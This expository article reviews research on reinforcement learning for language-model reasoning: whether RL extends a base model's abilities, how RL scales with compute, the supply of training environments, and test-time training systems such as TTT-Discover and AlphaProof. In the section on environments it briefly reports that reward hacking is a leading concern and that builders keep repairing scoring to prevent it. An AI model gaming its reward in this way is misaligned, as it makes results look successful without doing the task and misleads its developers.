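Abdulsalam and colleagues used a rewriting game with 20 letters. If the rules allow *bc* to shrink to *a* and *ae* to shrink to *c*, then *bae* shrinks to *bc* and then to *a*. They pre-trained a model on chains of single steps, then used GRPO to train it to shrink long strings to one letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, but not on whether the steps obeyed the rules. On the harder problems, writing out every step would exceed this limit.

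The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts. After training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by shrinking *bae* directly to *a*, and reused the combined steps on other problems. These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training.

A second copy learned by imitating its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it picked up many invalid shortcuts because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare in the copy trained with GRPO, which also learns from failures. This supports the suggestion that learning from failed attempts explains much of the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation.

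The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, using invented symbols so that the model couldn't rely on text from its earlier training. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, out of 40 at each level. Before this training, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required that shortcut.

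These results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures that the base model practically never produces. But the problems were hard because of the token limit. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved many of them one step at a time, so the new ability may be a shorter way to get answers the base model could already reach.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied difficulty without using a token limit. They pre-trained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution only if every step was right. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised accuracy at one attempt but never coverage at 128 attempts, as in the crossover experiment. On longer problems, coverage rose by up to 42 points, and it rose consistently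 when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered.

Reinforcement learning also depended on what the model had seen in pre-training. When Zhang and colleagues moved the problems to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school, reinforcement learning failed if simple examples of that setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less. With 1%, it succeeded even on the longest problems.

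Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two camps, because critics tested familiar mathematics while supporters tested unfamiliar tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the training run in the table above. The 7-billion-weight model failed 31% of the new problems even with 256 attempts, so it had room to improve, and it could solve many of its training problems, though rarely, yet its coverage still fell. The small number of training problems may explain this better.

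### Combining skills and inventing them

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found less novelty. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B had to either apply a list of arithmetic operations or recover the starting number from the result. Some copies first learned from examples that worked only forwards, some from examples that worked only backwards, and some from a mixture. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The mixed copies reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which puzzle. None invented a new method. However, the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and in the rewriting game nothing new had appeared by then either.

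Several studies find that models can learn to combine skills they already have. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues count such combinations as new skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues reply that Yuan's group started from a large pre-trained model, whose training data may have included similar combinations.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the training tasks. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), training on single operations raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from about 5% to 15%, while training on other combinations raised it to 43%. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that practising mathematical skills separately didn't reliably help a model combine them. Separate practice seems to work better in programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practised writing six basic types of simulation program, then wrote correct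 programs for 60–70% of tasks that combined them in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity.

Both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* also included problems that called for a qualitatively different approach, and there accuracy stayed near zero after training.

### A ceiling that can move

Yue and colleagues have shown that common reinforcement learning runs on familiar mathematics mostly make existing solutions more reliable, and sometimes make rarer ones less likely. Their opponents have shown that this isn't always the case, because models can also learn to combine known steps into procedures that were previously out of practical reach. Neither side has run such tests on a frontier model, which would require access to its base model. The largest model in the crossover experiment had 32 billion weights.

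The base model's coverage limits where a developer can begin training, but not necessarily where training ends. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's reach provide no signal. The cost per useful group rises from the earlier figure of about $100, at a success rate of one in a thousand, to about $100,000 at one in a million.

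Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. If a problem needs two unusual steps and the model takes each of them 1% of the time, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Practice on problems that need only one of the steps might raise each to 50%, and the model would then solve the original problem a quarter of the time. Repeating this can take a model far beyond its original coverage curve, if someone can supply the intermediate problems and a reward for each. If the missing step is an idea that the model never produces, there may be no easier problem that teaches it, and the small models in these studies showed little sign of finding such ideas on their own.

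## How well does reinforcement learning scale with compute?

Training on harder problems and for longer can raise the limit of what a model can do, but the developer has to pay for the extra compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to get the same gain as from 100 times more inference compute.

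### The training panel of the o1 chart

In the test-time panel of the o1 chart, AIME accuracy rises by about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. In the reinforcement learning panel, which also covers a hundredfold increase, accuracy rises only from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 17 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 3.6 tenfold increases. Ord calls the slope half that of inference and rounds the 3.6 up to four, which gives the factor of 10,000.

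A second chart, from the o3 launch in April 2025, uses another version of the AIME. It covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over the whole range, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude, which is very close to half the slope for inference compute.

Ord also checks the estimate by comparing how many tokens two models need to reach the same score. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens, so ten times the reinforcement learning had about the same effect as three times the inference. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on software and science benchmarks. This would fit the same rate if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount, so the comparison can't confirm it.

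The newsletter SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pre-training can't explain the differences between them, though better training problems or algorithms could.

The two methods also measure slightly different things. The token comparison holds the length of the reasoning fixed, while a training curve includes the benefit of longer chains of thought, which usually lengthen during training. The training curve should therefore show a larger gain. Ord gets nearly the same rate from both methods, which may be partly luck.

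### What the next tenfold increase costs

The first reasoning models used perhaps 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Using ten times as much for reinforcement learning raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. This improved performance as much as using three times as many tokens each time the model is used, which Ord calls a great deal for a company with many users.

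A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning becomes a worse deal as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training cost. If reinforcement learning costs r times as much as pre-training, the increase multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). The last column of the table extends Ord's arithmetic to compare the cost of more training with the cost of more tokens. Tripling the tokens adds twice the current deployment cost, so extra training is cheaper if it costs less than that.

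| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | A tenfold increase multiplies total training cost by | It beats tripling the tokens if deployment costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.04 times current training cost |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 times |
| 100% | 5.5 | 2.3 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 | 4.1 times |

A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Even there, a developer that spends five times as much on deployment as on training would benefit overall from one more tenfold increase. But its training would then cost 5.5 times as much, and its deployment spending would have to grow enormously to justify another tenfold increase.

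Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning gets 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training, because so much of it consists of generating attempts at tasks. The same number of operations therefore costs roughly twice as much, so spending on reinforcement learning matches spending on pre-training before its compute does. But most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final runs. If final runs took a third of the research budget and the rest stayed fixed, multiplying their cost by 5.5 would multiply the whole budget by only 2.5.

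### From AIME scores to GPT generations

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, because reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference. To scale reinforcement learning that much from Grok 4, he calculates, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the existing one, then use five years of the world's electricity.

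The slopes are readings from published charts, but the rest is much less certain. Ord calls the comparison with GPT generations an "educated guess". He has to assume that an exchange rate from one mathematics exam holds for general ability. He also has to assume that other companies' training scales no better than OpenAI's, which he infers from their models being about equally good. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used, so Ord relies on a widespread belief that o3's reinforcement learning took far less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of its pre-training.

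Some of these uncertainties matter more than others. The table shows how much more reinforcement learning a GPT-sized jump would take under different assumptions. The second row uses Jones's rate for Hex.

| Inference worth 100 times the training | Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference | It needs the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
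| 225 times | About 50,000 times | 225 times |

No company could reach either figure in the middle column. Those in the last column would multiply total training compute by about 110 to 500, starting from the point where reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. That would be expensive, but it is at most about five times the hundredfold step between earlier GPT models. Ord's pessimism therefore depends mainly on the slope.

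### Epoch AI's reply

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI questioned the slope because he had read it from a handful of data points on charts with the compute figures removed, and because details that outsiders can't see can change such trends. OpenAI later published a version of the o1 chart that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. This weakens the objection about the missing figures, but there are still few data points.

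Epoch AI's more important argument is that better algorithms can make performance improve faster as compute increases. In one academic comparison, a newer recipe's scaling curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Epoch AI concedes that the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and that much of the later effort went into new domains. Teaching a model to use spreadsheets, for example, may be a worthwhile use of compute even if it doesn't raise the model's AIME score.

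These are good reasons to expect that the slope has improved since o3, but they aren't measurements of it. Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often more efficient than extra training when it can solve the task. It suggests that Ord underrates inference because he mostly leaves out repeated attempts. Counting them would widen the gap between the two slopes.

### Ceiling and speed

The academic comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on finding out how different recipes behave as training continues. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and measured its success rate on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. The results followed an S-curve:

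$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the rate approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Two hypothetical recipes show why the ceiling and the speed need separate numbers. Both start at 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 16,000 GPU-hours.

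| GPU-hours | Fast recipe, ceiling 60% | Slow recipe, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28% | 26% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 32,000 | 59% | 53% |
| 128,000 | 60% | 64% |

A researcher who compares two reinforcement learning setups at only 8,000 GPU-hours can pick the wrong one, because the setup that improves more slowly at first may have a higher performance ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, as did using larger batches of problems. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

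Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The change helped because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training algorithm compares the two. Some apparent limits of reinforcement learning are thus limits of a particular implementation. Other popular adjustments, such as the choice of which problems to practise first, mostly changed the speed of learning.

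The final recipe, ScaleRL, combined existing methods and reached a higher performance ceiling than four established recipes, including GRPO. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its largest run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

These curves are far steeper than Ord's. In one comparison, ScaleRL had a B of about 2, which means a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with four times the compute. OpenAI's models took 10,000 times the compute to cover a similar range of AIME scores. A likely explanation is that the formula describes one model, one recipe and one fixed set of problems, while OpenAI's curve spans two models and probably many changes to the training. The long straight line may consist of several short S-curves, each starting when a change of model, data or recipe raises the ceiling. If so, its slope depends on how often developers find such changes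 as well as how much compute they use.

Forecasters can't tell from early results which kind of curve a training run is following. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were nearly identical. The runs then continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute used. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts held up well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning. Since forecasts can go wrong within a single doubling of compute, forecasts over four or six orders of magnitude deserve little confidence, whether Ord's or more hopeful ones.

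The latest curve from a large company has the same ambiguity. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success rates on training tasks rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, both with one attempt per task and with 16, and that accuracy on unseen tasks rose smoothly. Meta doesn't say how much compute the steps took, so outsiders can't compare the slope with OpenAI's. Meta also penalised long thinking during training. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again and improved further.

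### Better base models learn faster

The gain from reinforcement learning compute also depends on the starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where small models play well enough to be informative and every puzzle has an exact solution. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained selected models on puzzles with GRPO.

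Models with more pre-training performed better after reinforcement learning and gained more from each tenfold increase in its compute. A small check with a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. A single slope for reinforcement learning is therefore misleading, since the next base model may have a steeper one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly argues that scaling depends on both total compute and how the base model interacts with the mix of problems.

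Shen and colleagues used their fitted curves to calculate how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. These shares were chosen to maximize accuracy with one attempt. With 16 attempts, extra pre-training was often the better use of compute. By this standard, an equal split, as at xAI, would be too much reinforcement learning. But the rise in the share is more interesting than the percentages, which are no guide to what a laboratory should do, because frontier training runs use at least 100,000 times more compute than these experiments covered and chess puzzles are a narrow skill.

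### Running out of tasks

More reinforcement learning requires more attempts, and the model needs problems to practise on. Khatri and colleagues scaled up by going through the same problems many times. They permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved on at least 90% of attempts, so the set of useful problems shrank as the model improved. Repetition also has risks, since coverage of new problems fell during Yue and colleagues' long run on a small set.

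For the hypothetical model pre-trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, making 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 100,000 problems would use about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Matching the pre-training compute would take 7.5 million such problems. Longer tasks use more compute, so 75,000 would be enough at a million tokens per attempt. Another tenfold increase in compute would require 750,000 of these longer tasks, which would cost $750 million to build at $1,000 each.

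Long tasks need an environment, which is software where the model can act, and a way to score the result. Big Technology describes an environment for banking websites whose builders have to account for almost every step a user might take. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, was a growing area after mathematics and code. Reward hacking was a leading concern, and builders have to keep repairing the scoring to prevent it. The interviewees also found it hard to manage a growing number of task builders without losing quality. Adding tasks is harder than adding identical chips, because each new task may have faulty scoring.

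Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the computing cost of a frontier training run at about half that amount. SemiAnalysis estimates that Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which supply human data and environments, each have annual revenue above $1 billion, and that several much younger firms have around $100 million.

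SemiAnalysis takes this growth as evidence that the market will supply as much good data as developers are willing to pay for. The growth certainly shows strong demand, but whether tasks run short before compute does depends on how well skills transfer. A modest number of environments will cover a lot of work if training on one banking website teaches a model to use most others, but if every kind of work needs its own environments, people will have to build tasks as fast as companies install chips. Big Technology reports some generalisation, though one person it interviewed described "fundamental limitations".

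### Has cheap scaling ended?

In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't quite spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training but were probably close. He expected a further tenfold or hundredfold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Developers still publish very little data that could test how well reinforcement learning scales with compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of its pre-training compute. By contrast, Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. This account is second-hand, and post-training compute exceeds pre-training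 compute sooner when the base model is smaller. The three large developers have released no comparable figures for their 2026 models.

OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out seven months apart. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 50. A company whose training compute grew 2.6 times a year, like the world's AI compute capacity, would need almost two years for the tenfold increase and about four for the hundredfold one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects this to continue through 2026, but within a few years their share may be so large that they can grow only about as fast as chip production.

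Capabilities have kept rising in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has solved open Erdős problems. Ord allowed for another jump or two, so these solutions don't contradict him, and their high inference cost fits his expectation that further gains would come with heavier use of inference.

But several things improved at once, and public evidence can't separate their effects. More compute alone didn't guarantee a lead in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, despite its record amount of pre-training data, wasn't judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 by reviewers. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had.

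Pre-training may also be improving again. Ord's wider conclusion, that inference is the only kind of compute scaling left, assumes that pre-training has stalled. Meta says its new pre-training methods reach the same capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has fixed its pre-training problems. If those claims hold up, Ord could be right about the slope of reinforcement learning but wrong that only inference is left to scale. And if the chess results carry over to frontier models, better pre-training would make that slope steeper.

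## What does training on the test problem itself add?

Unlike reinforcement learning done in advance, test-time training has to help with only one problem. It doesn't matter if the weight changes make the model worse at everything else, because the developer can discard them afterwards.

### From local learning to language models

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the idea to locally weighted regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Suppose you want to estimate the temperature at 3 p.m. from scattered readings. A straight line through the whole day's readings fits badly, but a line through the readings between 2 and 4 p.m. fits well. To estimate the temperature at 8 p.m., you fit a new line to the evening readings. A model far too simple to describe the whole day can therefore give a good answer for any hour. By the 1990s, researchers called this local learning.

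Local learning takes its practice data from the training set, so it helps less when the test case is unlike anything in it. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), Yu Sun and colleagues made the practice data from the test case itself. A new photograph has no label, but software can, for example, hide part of it and train the network to fill in the gap. If the network uses some of the same layers to classify photographs, practice at one task can help with the other. Sun and colleagues updated the weights on each test case before the network made its prediction. Accuracy rose substantially when the test data differed from the training data and held steady otherwise. A comparison network had practised the extra task only during training, so the improvement over it came from the updates at test time.

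Other researchers have since brought local learning to language models by finding training texts similar to the prompt and training on them before the model answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a related line of work, also called test-time training, on recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Some recent designs treat that memory as a set of weights and each update to it as a training step that makes earlier text easier to recall. These networks train on a long context while reading it in order to remember it, whereas the methods below aim to solve a problem the model would otherwise fail.

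### Practising on a puzzle's own examples

Akyürek and colleagues tested their method on ARC, the grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Normally a language model would read the pairs in its prompt and answer with its weights unchanged. Akyürek and colleagues trained it on the pairs first:

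1. The software hides the answer from one pair and presents the other pairs as examples. A puzzle with four pairs yields four practice puzzles with known answers.
2. It rotates, flips or recolours the grids and shuffles the order of the pairs, which produces up to 250 practice puzzles.
3. It trains a small LoRA add-on on the practice puzzles. Every ARC puzzle gets its own add-on.
4. The adjusted model solves several transformed copies of the real puzzle. The software reverses the transformation on each answer and takes a vote, first among copies with the same transformation and then among the leading answers from every group. It submits the top two, since ARC allows two guesses.

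The main model had 8 billion weights and had already trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind. On the public evaluation set, it solved 18.3% of the puzzles without the procedure and 47.1% with it. The language model in BARC, another research group's system, solved 39.3% with a simpler form of test-time training and 53.0% with the procedure from Akyürek and colleagues. BARC could also use program synthesis, in which a model writes a program for the rule and runs it on the new grid. Adding this raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%.

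The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training puzzles than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that the model's pre-training data may have included the public puzzles, which would inflate the public score.

In tests with a smaller model on 80 puzzles, the whole procedure multiplied the number of solved puzzles by about six. Without the rotations, flips and recolouring, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles than with the whole procedure. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on separate pairs instead of whole practice puzzles, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one add-on. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights did equally well after the training, although the larger one had done better before it.

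The benefit was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. With ten worked examples per task, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Tasks with a clear pattern, such as closing brackets in the right order, gained most. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions, which takes step-by-step work, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. In all these experiments the models answered without a chain of thought, so the results don't show how much the method would help a reasoning model. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 82.8% on the public ARC puzzles.

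The procedure also requires examples with known answers. Every ARC puzzle includes them, but someone who asks how many ways there are to colour a cube usually has none.

### Practising on variants of a theorem

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, can make its own practice problems because Lean checks the proofs. A network with 3 billion weights suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how hard the rest will be. A tree search uses these estimates to choose which steps to explore (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

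The main training used about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem with a long search, another model writes variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, sometimes millions of them. AlphaProof then undergoes more reinforcement learning on these variants. This gets around the lack of training signal from a hard theorem, because AlphaProof can solve some of the variants.

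Hubert and colleagues found that extending the tree search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of solved problems by over 10 percentage points, on both past Olympiad and Putnam competition problems. Training on variants added another 15 points on both sets.

The 15 points reflect both the training and a huge increase in compute, though. Training used hundreds of TPU-days per problem, compared with half a TPU-day for the longest search. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added roughly 10 points. At that rate, extending it by another factor of 360, to 180 TPU-days, would have added another 10 points without any weight updates. The gains might well have levelled off instead, and Hubert and colleagues say that training often solves problems that a larger search can't.

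At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it achieved a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

A model can also train on the test problem itself if software can score its attempts on a fine scale, as when the goal is to write the fastest program for some calculation.

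Fixed-weight search was already succeeding on such problems. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a store of programs and their scores. It puts promising programs in a prompt, along with information about earlier attempts, and has a language model write a modified version. It then runs and scores the new program and adds it to the store. It uses rules inspired by evolution to choose which programs to modify or combine and to keep the store varied. The prompts get better as the store improves, but the language model's weights stay the same.

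Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the store and added weight updates. Their system, TTT-Discover, appeared in January 2026 and uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each step goes as follows:

1. The software selects eight solutions from the store.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, or 512 in total.
3. The software scores the attempts and adds good ones to the store.
4. A single update changes a LoRA add-on, using all 512 scores.

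A run has 50 steps and a total of 25,600 attempts. Attempts average 16,000 tokens, so the model writes about 410 million tokens per run, which costs around $500.

Two changes set this apart from ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual aim is a high average reward, because people will use the trained model again and again. Here only the best solution matters, and the model that found it can be useless afterwards. Apart from a scale factor, TTT-Discover therefore maximises

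$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

R is the reward and 𝔼 is the average over attempts. When β is close to zero, the formula gives nearly the average reward. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward. Suppose a cautious model earns a reward of 1.0 every time, while a risky one earns 1.5 on a tenth of its attempts and 0.8 on the rest. Their average rewards are 1.0 and 0.87, so ordinary training would favour the cautious model. With β = 10, the formula gives 1.0 and 1.27, so the risky model scores higher.

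In the policy gradient, the multiplier for each attempt becomes e^(βR) divided by its average, minus 1. For the risky model, that is about +8.9 for an attempt that earns 1.5 and −0.99 for one that earns 0.8. Another term keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. No fixed β worked well throughout training, because a large value made early training unstable and a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. The software therefore adjusts β separately for each starting solution.

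The other change is the choice of starting solutions. TTT-Discover gives each stored solution s a priority:

$$\text{priority}(s) = Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Q(s) is the best reward from any attempt that started at s, or the reward of s itself if the model hasn't built on s yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. T is the number of times the search has built on any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants, and c is a constant. The first term favours solutions that have led to good results, and the second favours those the search has rarely built on. The rule comes from game-playing programs like AlphaZero, but TTT-Discover uses the best result instead of the average.

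### Records, ties and failures

The mathematical result that attracted the most attention concerns Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that, when each member of the second group is subtracted from each member of the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} are a better split than {1, 2} and {3, 4}, because they give four differences that occur once each, while the other split gives −2 twice.

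As n grows, the lowest possible count divided by n approaches a constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had shown that the constant lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. Finding a better way to spread the first group over the range would lower the upper bound, and a computer can easily check the result.

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
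| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| 25,600 separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 |

TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's result by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record. However, separate attempts by the same model, without training or reuse of earlier solutions, achieved more than a third of that improvement. The full improvement closed only about 2.5% of the gap between the known limits.

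The gains were larger for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips. In a past competition to speed up an operation used in predicting protein structures, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds on an H100 chip, and TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161. On the older A100, the kernel took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry, even though training had measured speed only on the H100. The competition's organisers found the kernel's approach similar to the best human ones but better executed. They warned that its less precise numbers could cause trouble in full-scale use. Timings also depend on the software installed on the chip, and Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, measured the same kernel at 1,262 microseconds on their own H100 setup.

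Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including those where TTT-Discover set no record. In a second kernel competition, its code was not significantly faster than the best human entry. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on one of two inequalities about how a function overlaps with its own mirror image, and it only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square. In one programming contest, it beat the top human score of 566,997 by 65 points.

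On a benchmark for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method. But OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 using the same model with frozen weights, so training can't have added much. An MIT biologist who reviewed the result cautioned that better scores on such benchmarks don't always lead to new biological insights.

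### Training and reuse depend on each other

To find out what each part of the system contributed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the first kernel task with parts removed. All the versions made the same number of attempts. The times come from their own test software, so the full system's figure differs from the official one.

| Weight updates | Starting point for attempts | Best kernel (microseconds) |
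|---|---|---|
| Favour the best attempt | Promising earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Favour a high average | Promising earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| None | Promising earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Favour the best attempt | From scratch every time | 5,274 |
| Favour a high average | From scratch every time | 5,329 |
| None | From scratch every time | 5,352 |

When every attempt started from scratch, training made almost no difference. Reusing earlier solutions cut the time by 61% even with frozen weights. Adding training to this reuse cut the time by a further 42% when the objective favoured the best attempt, but by only 4% with ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average.

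These figures come from one task, and a lucky early discovery can determine a run's final result. The comparison is also measured in attempts rather than compute. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating it, so the frozen model, which only generates tokens, could have made about four times as many attempts with the same compute. The extra attempts might not have closed the gap, because its scores had stopped improving.

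### Keeping notes instead of changing weights

A frozen model may stop improving because it has no good way to use information from earlier attempts. Written notes could provide that information. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), using a method called TTME. They took the search procedures from TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, a 2025 system that combines an AlphaEvolve-style search with reinforcement learning on the problem. They replaced the weight updates with two sets of notes, which the model revises every two steps.

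The first set of notes holds practical lessons. For example, one note covers a setting that the model kept passing to a random-number function that doesn't accept it, and gives the code to use instead. The second set holds the ideas behind changes that improved a score. For each starting solution, the model picks one of these ideas and writes an instruction for applying it. Half of the new attempts follow such an instruction, and the other half get only the practical lessons.

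Liu and colleagues tested five mathematical tasks: Erdős's minimum overlap problem, three inequalities about a function and its mirror image, and filling a 29 × 29 grid with +1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. The table shows seven of their nine comparisons. The ThetaEvolve rows and the TTT-Discover row use different versions of the 8-billion-weight model.

| Task and better direction | Search and model | Frozen weights | Weight updates | Frozen weights with notes |
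|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap, lower | TTT-Discover, 120 billion | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First inequality, lower | TTT-Discover, 120 billion | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| First inequality, lower | TTT-Discover, 8 billion | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
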